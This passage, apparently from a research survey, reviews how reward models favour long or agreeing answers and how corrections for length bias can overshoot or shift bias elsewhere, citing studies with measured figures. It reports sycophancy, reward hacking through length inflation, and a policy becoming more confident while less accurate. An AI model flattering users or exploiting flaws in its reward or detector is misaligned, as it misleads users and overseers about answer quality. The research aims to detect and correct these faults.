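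More recent methods still leave different amounts of correlation between reward and length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 after correction, the lowest of the methods it compared. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) controlled length better by rescaling rewards during policy training. Ordinary GRPO doubled the average response of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With rescaled rewards, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of chat quality, rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

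Corrections for length bias can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using correct answers averaging 171 words and padded versions averaging 477. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, penalised padding so much that they preferred a short wrong answer to a padded correct one more often than not.

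The researchers found a direction in each reward model's internal state that separated padded answers from short ones, and subtracted the state's component along that direction before computing the score. This reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

### Why agreement is harder to remove

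The same method failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. The table shows how often each uncorrected model preferred the answer the user suggested, counting only questions the model got right without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older model) | 63% | 60% |
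| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Llama 8B from the RewardBench 2 project | 58% | 99.6% |

Another approach adds counterfactual training pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite rejected responses to make them longer, vaguer, more sycophantic, or heavier in jargon or lists. They then trained reward models to prefer the original chosen response to the rewritten one. Across the five features, the models' disagreement with the majority of three human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length. For sycophancy, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already preferred sycophantic responses less often than people did, and the new pairs moved them further from the human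 choices.

Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement. In the earlier example at β = 0.5, subtracting 0.425 from the score of every agreeing response would keep agreement at 50%. They have not tested this penalty in training. It also requires a reliable way to detect both a false claim and agreement with it, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

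Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a penalty on length. The largest penalty shortened the average response to 170 tokens, from 204 without a penalty. But the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty had changed neither measure, so the researchers attribute both changes to the penalty.

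Sycophancy did not change significantly in that experiment, but length and agreement can be linked. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average than the others, so a length penalty could favour them.

A benchmark of existing responses can't reveal such side effects, because they appear only after a policy has been optimised against the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule them out. They recommend testing each correction with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Even then, the policy may have learned to exploit a feature nobody measured.
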